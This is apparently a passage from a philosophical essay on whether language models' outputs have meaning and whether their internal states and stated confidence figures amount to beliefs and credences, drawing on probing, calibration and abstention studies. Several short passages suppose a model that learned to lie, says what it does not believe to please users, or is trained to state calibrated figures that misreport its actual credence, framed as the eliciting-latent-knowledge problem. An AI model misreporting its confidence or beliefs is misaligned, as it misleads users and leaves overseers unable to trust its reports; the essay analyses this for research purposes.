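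### Whether the outputs mean anything

A short argument for this denial comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. It runs:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has suitable intentions.
2. Language models have no such intentions.
3. So what they produce has no literal meaning.

To support the premise about meaning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Her listeners can all see that it's a piece of sports equipment, so they naturally think she means that kind of bat, which would make her statement true. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determines what "bat" means here, even though her listeners' reading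 is more sensible.

They extend the point to every word. Sounds and marks mean nothing by themselves, and people could have adopted endless different conventions for using them, so something about the speaker has to settle which convention applies. For example, "boot" is part of a car for a British speaker and footwear for a Canadian. The intention needn't be conscious. Sita has one if her concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat".

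Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that language models lack even this. A model has one numerical code for "bat", whichever kind of bat the writer meant. Its training rewards it for predicting tokens, and the same type of network can learn from protein data or brain scans, so nothing indicates to the model that its numbers stand for words. If it has any implicit beliefs, they are about which tokens tend to occur together.

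The point about "bat" seems weak, because it concerns only the first step of the processing. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2026) explains that at each layer, the network updates its numbers for a word in light of the words before it. The numbers for "bat" can therefore differ depending on whether the preceding sentence was about caves or baseball, and the difference can affect what the model writes. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit intention is just a connection from an internal representation to behaviour, so a model with two such states may come close to meeting their condition. They could still deny that the states represent animals and sports equipment, but settling that requires evidence about the model's internal states.

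Other critics reject the premise that meaning needs intentions. In a case like one that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen discuss, Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, which Gödel actually proved, and repeats this to her teacher. Lucy knows nothing true about Peano, but she has still said something false about him, because she got the name from people who use it for him. Mandelkern and Linzen think that language models get their words in the same way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a person who borrows a name must intend to use it as its source did. As Saul Kripke pointed out, someone who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark isn't talking about the emperor. But the aardvark case shows only that a contrary intention can break the connection with earlier users, not that the connection depends on an intention in the first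 place.

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever propose that a system can refer to whatever is the main cause of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model has one code for "Muhammad", and the main cause of the information linked to that code may be the boxer Muhammad Ali. A message meant to give another Muhammad's credit score would then refer to the boxer. This is a problem if the code never varies, but less of one if the network adjusts it to the context. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill suggest that words can get meaning from their relations to one another, as "and" may get its meaning from the inferences it allows. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that an electrical circuit can have the same pattern as "and" without meaning anything.

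Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald compare a language model to a photocopier, whose copy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful although the machine intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that the copy is meaningful, but only because the machine preserves what Rachel Carson meant. They argue that a language model isn't sensitive to meaning, since training would plausibly have produced the same model if people had used the same sentences with wildly different meanings. This test looks too strict, because a photocopier would also fail it, having made the same marks whatever Carson's words meant. A better objection to the comparison is that a language model, unlike the photocopier, puts together new sentences that perhaps nobody has ever meant.

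Even if the argument succeeds, it barely undermines accuracy scores. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can learn from a chatbot by pretending that a competent speaker wrote its answers, which gives the answers what they call ersatz meaning. An evaluator can score the answers on that basis. Sixty of System A's answers are true and forty are false when read as ordinary English replies, so its 90% figures are as badly calibrated as before. The argument would, however, rule out the claim that System A itself *said* anything false.

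### Representations inside the model

A model's internal states might have content even if its sentences don't. Goldstein and Levinstein compare such a model to someone who pronounces French sentences without knowing any French. The sentences may mean nothing when she says them, but she still has beliefs.

They test language models against five conditions that philosophers have proposed for representation. A system's internal states should carry information about the world, affect what the system does, take part in recognisable reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection. Their main example is an experiment by Li and colleagues, who trained a model on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or describing the board. The researchers then trained probes to identify whether each of the 64 squares was black, white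 or empty from the model's activations, which are its temporary internal states. The probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time.

The probes might have been computing the position from traces of the moves, rather than reading one the model had already encoded. To check, the researchers altered the activations to encode a different board. The model's predictions changed to match, and included moves that were illegal in the real game. The researchers had also left a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it did equally well on those, so it can't simply have memorised the games.

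The altered states are false in a straightforward sense. If a state represents a square as white when the moves so far have left it black, the state is wrong, and the model's predictions become wrong too. This is true whether or not the model has beliefs or its outputs mean anything.

An experiment by Shai and colleagues bears more directly on confidence. They trained models on sequences generated by a process with hidden states, and found that the activations encoded information about how probable each hidden state was, given the sequence so far. Because they had designed the process, they knew the correct probabilities and could compare the model's internal states with them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe the encoded information as, in effect, the model's credences.

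*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* takes the opposite view, that language models complete patterns in text and do not form beliefs or models of the world. On this view, a fluent answer about typhus reflects which words tend to follow which, not a judgment about the patient. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a similar objection, that models are "stochastic parrots", by pointing out that representing the world can be a good way to predict text. The Othello model only had to predict moves, and tracking the board helped it do so.

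The Othello result is a good reply to the claim that completing patterns excludes having a model of the world, but it doesn't show that a chatbot has a model of any particular subject. Typhus is a much harder subject than Othello, whose rules are close to a grammar, with legal moves in place of grammatical sentences. Later work also suggests that the Othello model relies partly on a patchwork of rules of thumb.

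Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether language models have beliefs, even for systems that plan and carry out long programming tasks. Beliefs also have to guide action, together with desires, in a reasonably stable way, but a small change to a prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal. Perhaps each conversation produces a separate agent with its own beliefs, or perhaps the model has one steady aim, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says what it doesn't believe.

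### Four tests for a belief-like state

Finding information in a model is easier than finding out what the model takes to be true. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for identifying what a model takes to be true. Suppose researchers train a probe to read a number between 0 and 1 from a model's activations for each sentence the model processes. To test whether the number measures how far the model takes the sentence to be true, they start with sentences about capital cities.

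- **Accuracy.** On a subject the model knows well, the number should usually be high for true sentences and low for false ones. For example, "Canberra is the capital of Australia" gets 0.95 and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" gets 0.04.
- **Coherence.** The numbers should fit together logically. "Canberra is not the capital of Australia" should get about 0.05.
- **Uniformity.** The same way of reading the activations should work across subjects. A probe trained on capitals should also work on chemistry.
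- **Use.** The model should rely on the state. If the researchers alter the activations so that Sydney gets the high number and Canberra the low one, the model should start sending visitors to the Australian parliament to Sydney.

A probe could pass the accuracy test by picking up something other than truth, such as how often people write a sentence, since people write true sentences about capitals more often than false ones. Coherence is even easier to achieve without tracking truth, because a state that registered only whether a sentence contains the word "not" could give 1 to every plain sentence and 0 to its denial, which always add up to 1. Herrmann and Levinstein expect many structures in a model to be roughly coherent, even across a wide range of sentences, so they narrow the candidates by accuracy and by whether the model uses the structure.

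Uniformity comes in degrees, and Herrmann and Levinstein expect real models to fall somewhere in the middle. Researchers could use a highly uniform representation to discover what a model takes to be true in new areas. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this criterion departs from some popular definitions of belief, since on many accounts believing something doesn't require an internal representation.

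### How an accurate representation can be wrong

The accuracy criterion seems circular. If a state has to be accurate to count as belief-like, then it looks impossible for a model to have a false belief-like state.

The circularity disappears if the criterion applies to a way of representing things and not to each state separately. A column of mercury counts as a thermometer only if its height generally follows the temperature, but it can still give a wrong reading on a particular day. If the probe's numbers are on the right side of 0.5 for 95 out of 100 sentences about capitals, the other five can be the model's mistakes, provided that the model uses those states as it uses the rest. If "Toronto is the capital of Canada" gets 0.9 and the model plans a trip to Toronto to visit the Canadian parliament, the state is belief-like and false.

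Uniformity and use can extend this to subjects on which a model is mostly wrong. Suppose the same probe gives high numbers to 40 out of 50 false sentences about tropical diseases, and altering the underlying states changes which treatments the model recommends. That is a reason to think the model is badly mistaken about tropical diseases. Without the evidence about use, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model was mistaken or the probe didn't work on medicine.

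They would still have no way to begin studying a model that was wrong about everything. That limits what they could discover, but the model could still have false states. The kidnapped woman in the vat is wrong about nearly everything around her because her beliefs keep the content they had before she was kidnapped.

The circularity does cause a problem in practice, however. If researchers try a thousand probes and keep the one with the lowest Brier score on questions about capitals, that score is weak evidence about the model. To measure how accurate or well calibrated the model's states are, they need to test the probe on questions they didn't use to choose it.

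### From probabilities of words to degrees of belief

A state can represent something as true without having a degree of confidence, or credence. Keeling and Street make three claims about credences in language models. Their semantic claim is that researchers who attribute confidence to models generally mean it literally. Their metaphysical claim is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current methods may fail to measure them.

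A credence here means a real state that helps to cause behaviour, of the same kind as a person's credence but in a different material. The best argument that models have such states is that they might explain what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space by typed commands and then describe its layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might also do this by exploiting statistical patterns in language. Evidence from probes doesn't settle whether models have credences either. If a model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with the truth, a probe could predict the truth from those desires even though they weren't credences.

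One problem with measuring a model's credence is that its probabilities depend on temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens them before the model picks a token. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 the model gives "yes" a probability of 75% and "no" 25%. At a temperature of 0.5, the same model gives "yes" 90%, and at a temperature of 2 it gives "yes" about 63%. If the model has a credence, it presumably doesn't change when a user adjusts this setting. Keeling and Street think there may be a good reason to prefer a temperature of 1, since developers typically use it in training. But they see no explanation of why the frequency of an answer should match a credence.

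Another problem is that the model's probabilities concern tokens, whereas a credence concerns a proposition. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, propose a way to get from one to the other. We ask the model "Is it the case that p?" and let as(p) be the total probability of every reply that assents, such as "yes", "yeah" or "sure". Let ds(p) be the total probability of every reply that dissents. The model's credence in p is then

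cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose the assenting replies have a total probability of 0.6, the dissenting ones 0.2, and replies that do neither, such as refusals to discuss the subject, the remaining 0.2. The credence is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75. Using 0.6 would understate it, because the refusals have nothing to do with how likely p is.

Keeling and Street consider the same formula and reject it because it also leaves out replies like "probably" and "unlikely", which do express an attitude to p. Suppose the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.03, "no" 0.01 and "unlikely" 0.96. The formula gives the model a credence of 0.75 in p, although the model would nearly always call p unlikely. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedged replies deliberately, so that they can ask separately whether a model's hedges match its credence. That aim is reasonable, but the exclusion seems to produce the wrong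 credence here.

Models can also give different probabilities when the same question is worded differently, as in "Did Fincher direct Fight Club?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed Fight Club?", and Keeling and Street see no good reason to prefer one wording. Hofweber and colleagues add that the formula captures only the belief expressed in a model's answers, so it wouldn't work on a model that had learned to lie. The formula may therefore define a useful confidence output without showing that the model has a corresponding credence.

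### Why coherence norms might apply to some models and not others

Hofweber and colleagues argue separately about which models have beliefs. They grant that language models have states that represent the world, but they think a representation is a belief, rather than a supposition, only if truth is its standard of correctness.

When developers train a model only to predict text, its internal states are correct to the extent that they help with prediction. A simple but inaccurate picture of the world might help more than an accurate one, and so be more correct in this sense despite being false. Hofweber and colleagues therefore conclude that a purely predictive model has no beliefs. But if developers train the model further on people's ratings of its answers, and those ratings depend partly on truthfulness, its states may acquire the function of being true. A suitable connection to a camera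 might have the same effect. So might training on texts that developers selected because they were true, but not training on texts that merely happened to be true.

The same distinction determines which models ought to be coherent. Internet text contradicts itself, so if many writers affirm p and many others deny it, a model that predicts text well might have a credence above 0.5 in both p and its denial without being at fault. People are different because they learn from a world that contains no contradictions. If a model's states are supposed to be true, contradictory ones can't all succeed, and the accuracy-dominance argument applies to the model's credences as it does to ours. A model can fail this standard under the formula, which doesn't force the credences in p and its denial to add up to 1.

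This account depends on what the further training selects for. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that raters can reward only what they believe to be true. If most raters think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, training will favour states that lead the model to answer "Sydney". Those states do what training selected them to do, much as the rabbit's false alarms do, but it isn't obvious that they also have the function of being true.

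A model with both kinds of training may also be subject to two conflicting standards. If it contradicts itself, it may have failed to be coherent, or it may have succeeded in reproducing contradictory training text. To tell which, researchers would have to control how consistent the text was. Hofweber and some of his co-authors did this in related work, using partly artificial text, and the model's probabilities appear to have tracked how incoherent the text was.

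Even on this account, the states of a purely predictive model can be true or false, and researchers can measure their accuracy. But such a model lacks a standard that makes falsity a defect.

### Beliefs that their holder cannot change

Even models trained for truthfulness could fail a further condition on belief. Helton (2020), in *If You Can’t Change What You Believe, You Don’t Believe It*, argues that a state is a belief only if its holder can revise it in response to strong evidence against it. She reasons that rationality requires people to revise their beliefs in response to such evidence, and that it can require this only of someone who is able to do it with the psychological mechanisms and skills she already has. The revision can be involuntary, as recognising a loved one's voice is, and the person needn't be inclined to make it.

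A language model's weights, the numbers that developers adjust in training, normally stay fixed while people use it. Suppose a model gives Missoula as the capital of Montana. A user pastes in a page from the state government's website, and for the rest of the conversation the model correctly gives Helena. In a new conversation, it gives Missoula again.

Goldstein and Levinstein think that learning within a conversation is enough to meet Helton's condition. For example, a model is often better at naming someone's nationality after seeing a few examples about other people, and one study found that GPT-2, an early language model, learned from examples in a way that resembled Bayesian inference. Goldstein and Levinstein distinguish occurrent beliefs, which are present in the activations while the model is working, from dispositional beliefs, which are stored in the weights. The page from the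 website changed the occurrent state but not the stored one, so on Helton's view the model might have occurrent beliefs without dispositional ones.

Goldstein and Levinstein add that people also forget some of their beliefs. A closer comparison is a man with amnesia who accepts the correction about Montana, forgets it within the hour and again answers Missoula. Helton counts weakening, suspending or eliminating a state as revising it. If the man suspends his old belief for an hour, he may meet her condition, and the model would then seem to meet it too. If an hour isn't enough, she would have to say that he never believed Missoula was the capital, which is hard to accept.

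The change also has to be a response to evidence. A model that switched to Billings as soon as a user insisted on it would be complying rather than revising its answer rationally. Researchers could test for this by giving the model good evidence in some conversations and bare assertions in others. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that the notion of evidence makes sense for language models yet, since they don't perceive the world. But people can learn that Helena is the capital from a friend who comes from Montana, so there is no obvious reason to dismiss a pasted page just because it is text.

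Even if the stored state fails Helton's test and isn't a belief, it still represents Missoula as the capital, and in every new conversation it leads the model to send people with business at the state capitol to the wrong city. Helton accepts that a person can sincerely endorse something, act on it and reason from it without believing it. Her argument also starts from an obligation on the believer and the principle that "ought" implies "can". An ought-to-be doesn't imply that anyone can comply, so the stored state can be defective even if the model can never correct it.

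Accuracy norms therefore don't require belief in the full sense, but they do require more than content, since an imagined scene has content and is no worse for being false. A false state seems to be defective if it guides behaviour whose success normally depends on the state being true. When a self-driving car registers an obstacle, for example, it brakes, and braking normally succeeds because something really is in the way. A false picture of the world also guides what a purely predictive model does, but the model can predict the next word well even though the picture is false.

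Confidence can also have this kind of role. Suppose a program looks up an answer in a reference work whenever its internal figure for that answer is below 0.6. If the figures are generally too high, the program will skip searches it needed to make and so give more wrong answers. The figures are then defective, whether or not they are credences.

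## What a stated confidence measures

Researchers can get a confidence figure from a language model in several ways, and the figures for the same answer can differ widely. A program may use one figure to decide whether to look something up and show its users another. Anyone who says a model was too confident therefore has to specify which figure was too high.

### Four figures for one answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with the sample question "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" The options are Linus Pauling, Sugeno, Kazuo Tanaka and Golden Gate. The right answer is Sugeno, but suppose a model picks Tanaka.

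A researcher gets a token probability by reading off how likely the model is to produce each option's number right after the word "Answer:". Suppose Tanaka's number gets 0.55. Researchers often adjust these probabilities before using them by changing the temperature. Kumaran and his co-authors used a temperature of 4.1 for GPT-4o because this brought its probabilities into line with its success rate on a separate set of 1,000 questions.

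To get a stated confidence, the researcher shows the model the question and the model's own answer, then asks for a number from 0 to 100 or a phrase from a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

In repeated sampling, the researcher asks the question 16 times without the options, and another model groups the replies by meaning. If 12 of the 16 replies name Tanaka, the figure is 0.75.

A probe needs access to the model's internal activity. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) had models answer each question 50 times and trained a probe to predict the success rate from the activity the question produced. Suppose such a probe predicts a success rate of 0.40.

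Tanaka is wrong, so the Brier penalties are 0.30 for the token probability, 0.90 for the stated confidence, 0.56 for the samples and 0.16 for the probe. The figures can differ without any malfunction because they measure different things. The token probability measures how likely a number is to come next, given four options. The sampled figure measures how often the same answer returns, which need not reflect doubt. A model asked to name a planet might give eight different answers and be sure of each one. Matta and colleagues point out that sampling measures a credence only if we assume that variation in a model's replies matches its uncertainty about the world.

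I think an accuracy norm should score more than one of the four if more than one has a function. The user relies on the stated 95, so it is bad information whatever produced it. If an internal state determines whether the model answers at all, that state can also be too high or too low. The probe's 0.40 is different because the researchers built the probe. If the 0.40 had been badly wrong, the fault might have been theirs, unless the model itself uses the activity that the probe reads.

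In practice, there is often little choice but to use stated confidence. According to Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*, most providers of leading models don't reveal token probabilities, and running a long task ten times to compare the results is impractical. Asking a model to state its confidence takes only one extra question.

### Whether the figure is just more text

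A stated confidence might be nothing more than generated text. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated multiples of five between 80% and 100%. People write about their confidence in much the same way, so the models might have been imitating them.

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether a model's stated confidence reflects anything inside the model. They mainly used trivia questions and Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. Their prompt gave a question, the model's answer, a line break and then a request for a confidence rating. A language model processes text from left to right, so its activity at the line break can't depend on the request that follows. If the model made up its rating only when asked, shifting its activity at the line break toward higher or lower confidence should not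 have changed the rating.

Changing the activity at the line break had a marked effect on the stated confidence. The researchers took the average difference in activity between high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered it. The same changes made one token later had no effect. The researchers also copied the line-break activity from a low-confidence answer into a high-confidence one, leaving the question and answer unchanged, and the stated confidence fell. Copying between two high-confidence answers caused much less change, so disruption from the copying itself doesn't explain the result.

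They then blocked some of the routes by which information passes between tokens. Blocking the direct routes from the question and answer to the point where the model produces its rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control condition. Blocking the direct route from the line break to that point changed up to 21% of ratings with a short prompt. It had no effect with a longer prompt, perhaps because the information also travelled through the many words in between. The researchers think the line break is the main route in the cases they studied, but not the only one.

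In these results, the stated confidence depends on a state that forms before anyone asks for a rating, which counts against the view that the figure is just text. The model also does more than restate its token probabilities, since six measures based on them together explained only 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38%. Imitation could still affect the number, for example if a model turns a graded internal signal into the round numbers that people like to use.

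### Confidence and the decision to answer

A state that affected only ratings would be a poor candidate for a credence, since credences also guide what their holders do. The experiment with the Rosenblatt question tested whether the state also guides what models do by letting them decline to answer.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 four-option questions and got 63.7% right. When given the same questions with a fifth option to decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token-based confidence in the first round predicted which questions it would decline, and this effect was about ten times as large as the effect of question difficulty. At a confidence of about 77%, it was as likely to decline as to answer.

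The researchers also altered the activity of Gemma 3 27B. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. This large effect is weaker evidence about confidence than it seems, because of how they chose the direction to push in. They compared questions on which the model strongly preferred its best answer to declining with questions on which it preferred that answer only slightly. This direction may partly encode a tendency to decline, which would affect how often the model declined even if that tendency had nothing to do with confidence in the answer. The predictions from the first round don't have this problem, because the model couldn't decline in that round.

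Stated confidence also helped to predict whether a model would decline, even after the researchers accounted for token-based confidence. This held for all four models they analysed, although stated confidence was worse than token-based confidence at separating right answers from wrong ones. The two measures were only loosely correlated, at about 0.3 to 0.4. In Gemma, a probe on the activity just before the answer explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token-based confidence. Adding either measure to the activity did little to improve the prediction of the other. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that both are "lossy readouts of a richer internal representation".

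On this account, a stated confidence is an incomplete report of a state that affects behaviour. That state seems to contain little information about which answers are right. As the researchers pushed Gemma from low to high confidence, the share of questions it answered rose from a third to 93%, but its accuracy on those it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%. At low confidence, it declined most questions but was not very good at picking out the ones it would have got wrong.

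### Correctness and readiness to commit

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) compared how well a model's stated confidence predicts whether its answer is correct and whether it will commit to that answer. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without being told what would come next. Each model then saw its answer again and chose between giving it to an imaginary user and saying "I don't know".

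The study measures how well confidence predicts correctness by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It measures how well confidence predicts the model's decision in the same way, by comparing answers the model stands by with answers it withholds. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating scale, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the model's decision than for correctness. For token probabilities, the average difference was indistinguishable from zero.

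A gap like this could arise even if the rating were an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model withholds every answer it rates below 70. Its ratings then predict its decisions perfectly, but they predict correctness only as well as the model's knowledge allows. To deal with this, Kumaran removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could predict. In the four models that answered without working through a problem first, the remainder still predicted the decision (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). He concludes that a stated confidence is better understood as a sign of readiness to commit to an answer than as an estimate of whether the answer is right.

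Evidence from inside the models supports the same conclusion. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activity just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, although the prompt had not yet mentioned withholding anything. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two probes relied on almost unrelated patterns of activity.

But we should expect much of this from anyone with mistaken beliefs. A student who has learned the wrong date for a battle will rate her answer highly and hand it in. Her confidence predicts what she does better than it predicts whether she is right, but it is still her credence. Misguided credences could likewise explain the part of a model's rating that predicts its decisions but not the truth. Kumaran accepts that a subjective estimate doesn't have to be accurate to count as confidence. His results are therefore evidence against using the rating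 as a measure of correctness, but they don't show that it fails to report a credence.

Unlike credence, readiness to commit also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. An experimenter could tell the model, before it gives its rating, that wrong answers will be penalized ten times as heavily. This should lower its readiness to commit but leave its credence unchanged. Kumaran compared a cautious and a neutral version of the later prompt, but only after the model had given its rating.

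Stated confidence is sometimes a better guide than token probabilities to whether an answer is right. In models that reason at length before answering, it separated right answers from wrong ones better in four of the seven cases where both measures were available. By the time such a model writes its final answer, its reasoning has resolved most of the uncertainty, so the probability of the last token is close to 1 whether the answer is right or wrong.

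This experiment gives no reason to treat the stated figure as a state in its own right. The later prompt repeated the model's answer but not its rating, so the rating couldn't have influenced the decision. Kumaran attributes the match between the rating and the decision to an internal state that affects both. A stated figure can have a role of its own if a system stores it and acts on it. Zhang and colleagues built a system that records a model's past tasks, its stated confidence in each and whether it succeeded. For a new task, the system finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model stated a similar confidence and calculates the model's success rate in them. It then shows the model some of this history, asks for a new figure and averages that figure with the success rate. If a model states 0.9 on tasks it gets right six times in ten, as System A does, this would pull its figure towards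 0.6.

In 23 of 24 comparisons, this method separated successes from failures at least as well as comparing ten samples did, and its calibration error was much lower. The confidence it produces is only partly a report of the model's present state. Half of it is a success rate taken from the record, which may make the figure better.

### How well calibrated and coherent current models are

Early work suggested that training language models on people's preferences turned well-calibrated predictors into overconfident assistants. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues found that token probabilities could be well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 then found that preference training had made calibration worse. Chatbots also stated high confidence figures.

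Current results only partly fit that account. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol up to 16 experimental results in biology and asked for the probability that a related hypothesis was true. Both models ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.752 and 0.737. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%, mainly because the probabilities they stated were too low.

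The researchers chose the hypotheses so that exactly half were true. The proportions in the original data were unequal, and a model that gives most proposed effects a low probability might do badly on the test even if that is a reasonable guess about biology. Telling the models to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but made their ranking worse. So the choice of hypotheses may explain some of the miscalibration, but probably not all of it.

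Training can correct much of this miscalibration. The researchers trained an open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a reward that fell as its Brier penalty rose. Its calibration error dropped to 0.032, and it ranked hypotheses better. When they trained a version on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, the improvement in calibration carried over but the improvement in ranking did not. The model had apparently learned to use the probability scale in general, but its knowledge of which evidence mattered was limited to the areas it was trained on.

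Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that a model's stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the number of steps taken so far. Averaging over the whole task also hid overconfidence that appeared only in the later stages.

On some measures, preference training seems less harmful than the GPT-4 result suggested. Matta and colleagues report that preference training and step-by-step reasoning both make confidence figures more useful, but that neither makes them coherent. One of their tests used questions with two parts, such as "Who is the mayor of the city where this author was born?" If the model learns the city, only the second part remains, so it should be at least as confident as before. With repeated sampling, the confidence of a Qwen reasoning model fell on 31% of such questions.

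Stated confidences broke this rule less often, but only because they were nearly always close to 100%. They did badly on another rule, that confidences in rival answers to a question should add up to 100%. They missed that total by about 500 percentage points on average, because the model was almost certain of each answer when asked about it separately.

Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, ran a simpler test. They asked models whether a label, such as "contradiction", applied to a pair of sentences, and separately whether it did *not* apply. The probabilities of "yes" to the two questions should add up to 1. Over 480 such pairs, the sum was off by 0.293 on average for Qwen3.8-27B's token probabilities and by 0.122 for its stated probabilities. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum was off by 0.064, still about five times what random variation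 between repeated calls would produce.

The direction of the errors is more revealing than their size. Qwen's token probabilities for a statement and its denial added up to less than 1 on average, and in 196 pairs the model rejected both. Its stated probabilities added up to slightly more than 1. If the model has a single credence in each statement, at least one of these methods is measuring it wrongly. Matta and colleagues point out that incoherent figures show either that the model's credences are incoherent or that the method doesn't measure them faithfully. They try to tell which by rewording the questions, since a faithful measure shouldn't change when only the wording does. Their sampled figures changed by 0.163 on average between paraphrases, so we can't confidently attribute the 31% to the model's credences.

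### Three faults behind one bad figure

System A states 90% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time. At least three kinds of internal state could produce that record.

| Fault | Credences behind the figures | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate credence | 0.9 on every question | Better evidence, or better use of it |
| Faulty report | 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.3 on the rest, as in System C | A better connection between the credence and the figure |
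| Misused language | 0.6 on every question, which the system always expresses as "90%" | A different translation of credences into numbers |

The Brier score is 0.33 in every case, but the faults are different. In the first, the system accurately reports a bad credence. In the second, its credences are excellent, but its reports don't distinguish its strong answers from its weak ones. In the third, it uses "90%" much as some people use "I'm pretty sure", and a user who knew this could read it as "60%". Knowing the system's habit wouldn't help in the second case, because it reports "90%" whether its credence is 0.9 or 0.3.

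Miao and Ungar believe that the fault usually lies in how models report their confidence. In three families of small open models, their probes could predict both success rates and stated confidence from internal activity, but the two predictions relied on almost unrelated patterns. When a model had to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply, the patterns for confidence and accuracy became opposed. Adjusting stated confidence to match the probe's estimate of accuracy improved calibration four- to sevenfold. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) likewise describes a "readout failure", citing probes with AUROCs of 0.6 to 0.8 on questions where stated confidence did little better than chance.

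This evidence shows that the models contain information that would improve their confidence figures, but it doesn't clearly show that they have good credences and misreport them. Miao and Ungar's probe read the models' activity before they had produced an answer, so it may have picked up signs that a question was hard, such as an obscure name, that the model never used to judge its answer. Similarly, an engineer could correct a thermometer's bad reading by measuring how much its casing had expanded in the heat, but this wouldn't mean that the thermometer had a correct reading and misreported it. If a credence has to guide what a system does, information the system never uses is not a credence.

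The abstention experiments give some reason to think that such unused information is common. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues found that once they had accounted for both kinds of confidence figure, no other information about correctness helped predict when Gemma 3 would decline to answer. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues could decode confidence and correctness from activity in several places in the same model, but altering that activity did not change the model's ratings.

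A model may also misuse the language of confidence, particularly when it expresses confidence through tone. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) finds that distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of another, can change a model's internal confidence without necessarily changing how decisive it sounds. If the wording stays the same while the internal confidence changes, the wording must be wrong for at least one of the two versions. Experimenters could test for this by asking for confidence on a different scale. A system that outputs "90%" out of habit might give quite different odds if asked how much it would stake on the answer, while still looking things up as often as before.

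Training makes the faults harder to tell apart. Suppose System A has a credence of 0.9 in each answer, and its developers train it to lower its Brier penalty. Stating 60% reduces the penalty from 0.33 to 0.24, so training will favour that figure. Training might lower the system's credences to 0.6, or it might teach the system to say "60%" when its credence is still 0.9. In the second case, the stated figures would be perfectly calibrated, but all of them would misreport the system's credence. A proper scoring rule gives a human forecaster a reason to be honest, but training depends on the actual results, which are the same in both cases.

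This is a version of a problem that researchers call eliciting latent knowledge. People can train a model on questions whose answers they can check, but a model that has learned to report what it represents as true and a model that has learned to give answers the checkers will accept can answer all of those questions identically. Their answers then differ only on questions that nobody can check. With credences, the problem arises even on questions whose answers we can check. We can look up who won the Rosenblatt Award, but not how confident a model was that Tanaka won it.

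The remaining way to tell whether the credence has changed is to observe what the system does. If System A looks up any answer in which its credence is below 0.7, and after training it states 60% but still looks nothing up, then probably only its report has changed. If it starts looking things up, its credence has probably changed too. This test isn't conclusive, because training might have changed the threshold for looking things up rather than the credence. To rule that out, the developers would have to find the internal state thought to be the credence, change it directly, and check that its other effects change as a credence's should.

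## Where the standard comes from when a system is built by agents

Developers who train a system to lower its Brier penalty have decided how its confidence figures ought to behave. Philosophers devised function-based accounts of epistemic norms for perception and belief in people and other animals, which no one designed. An AI system's states and outputs may have functions too, but these functions seem to come from its developers. "System A's figures ought to match its success rate" might then mean only that the developers wanted this, or that they ought to have brought it about. In either case, the standard would be an agential norm that applies to the system indirectly, through its developers.

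That conclusion rests on a confusion between setting a standard and being responsible for a failure to meet it. A clockmaker decides that a clock should strike on the quarter hour. If lightning then stops the clock, it is defective, although nobody is to blame. Designed things can therefore be subject to non-agential norms even if their designers set those norms.

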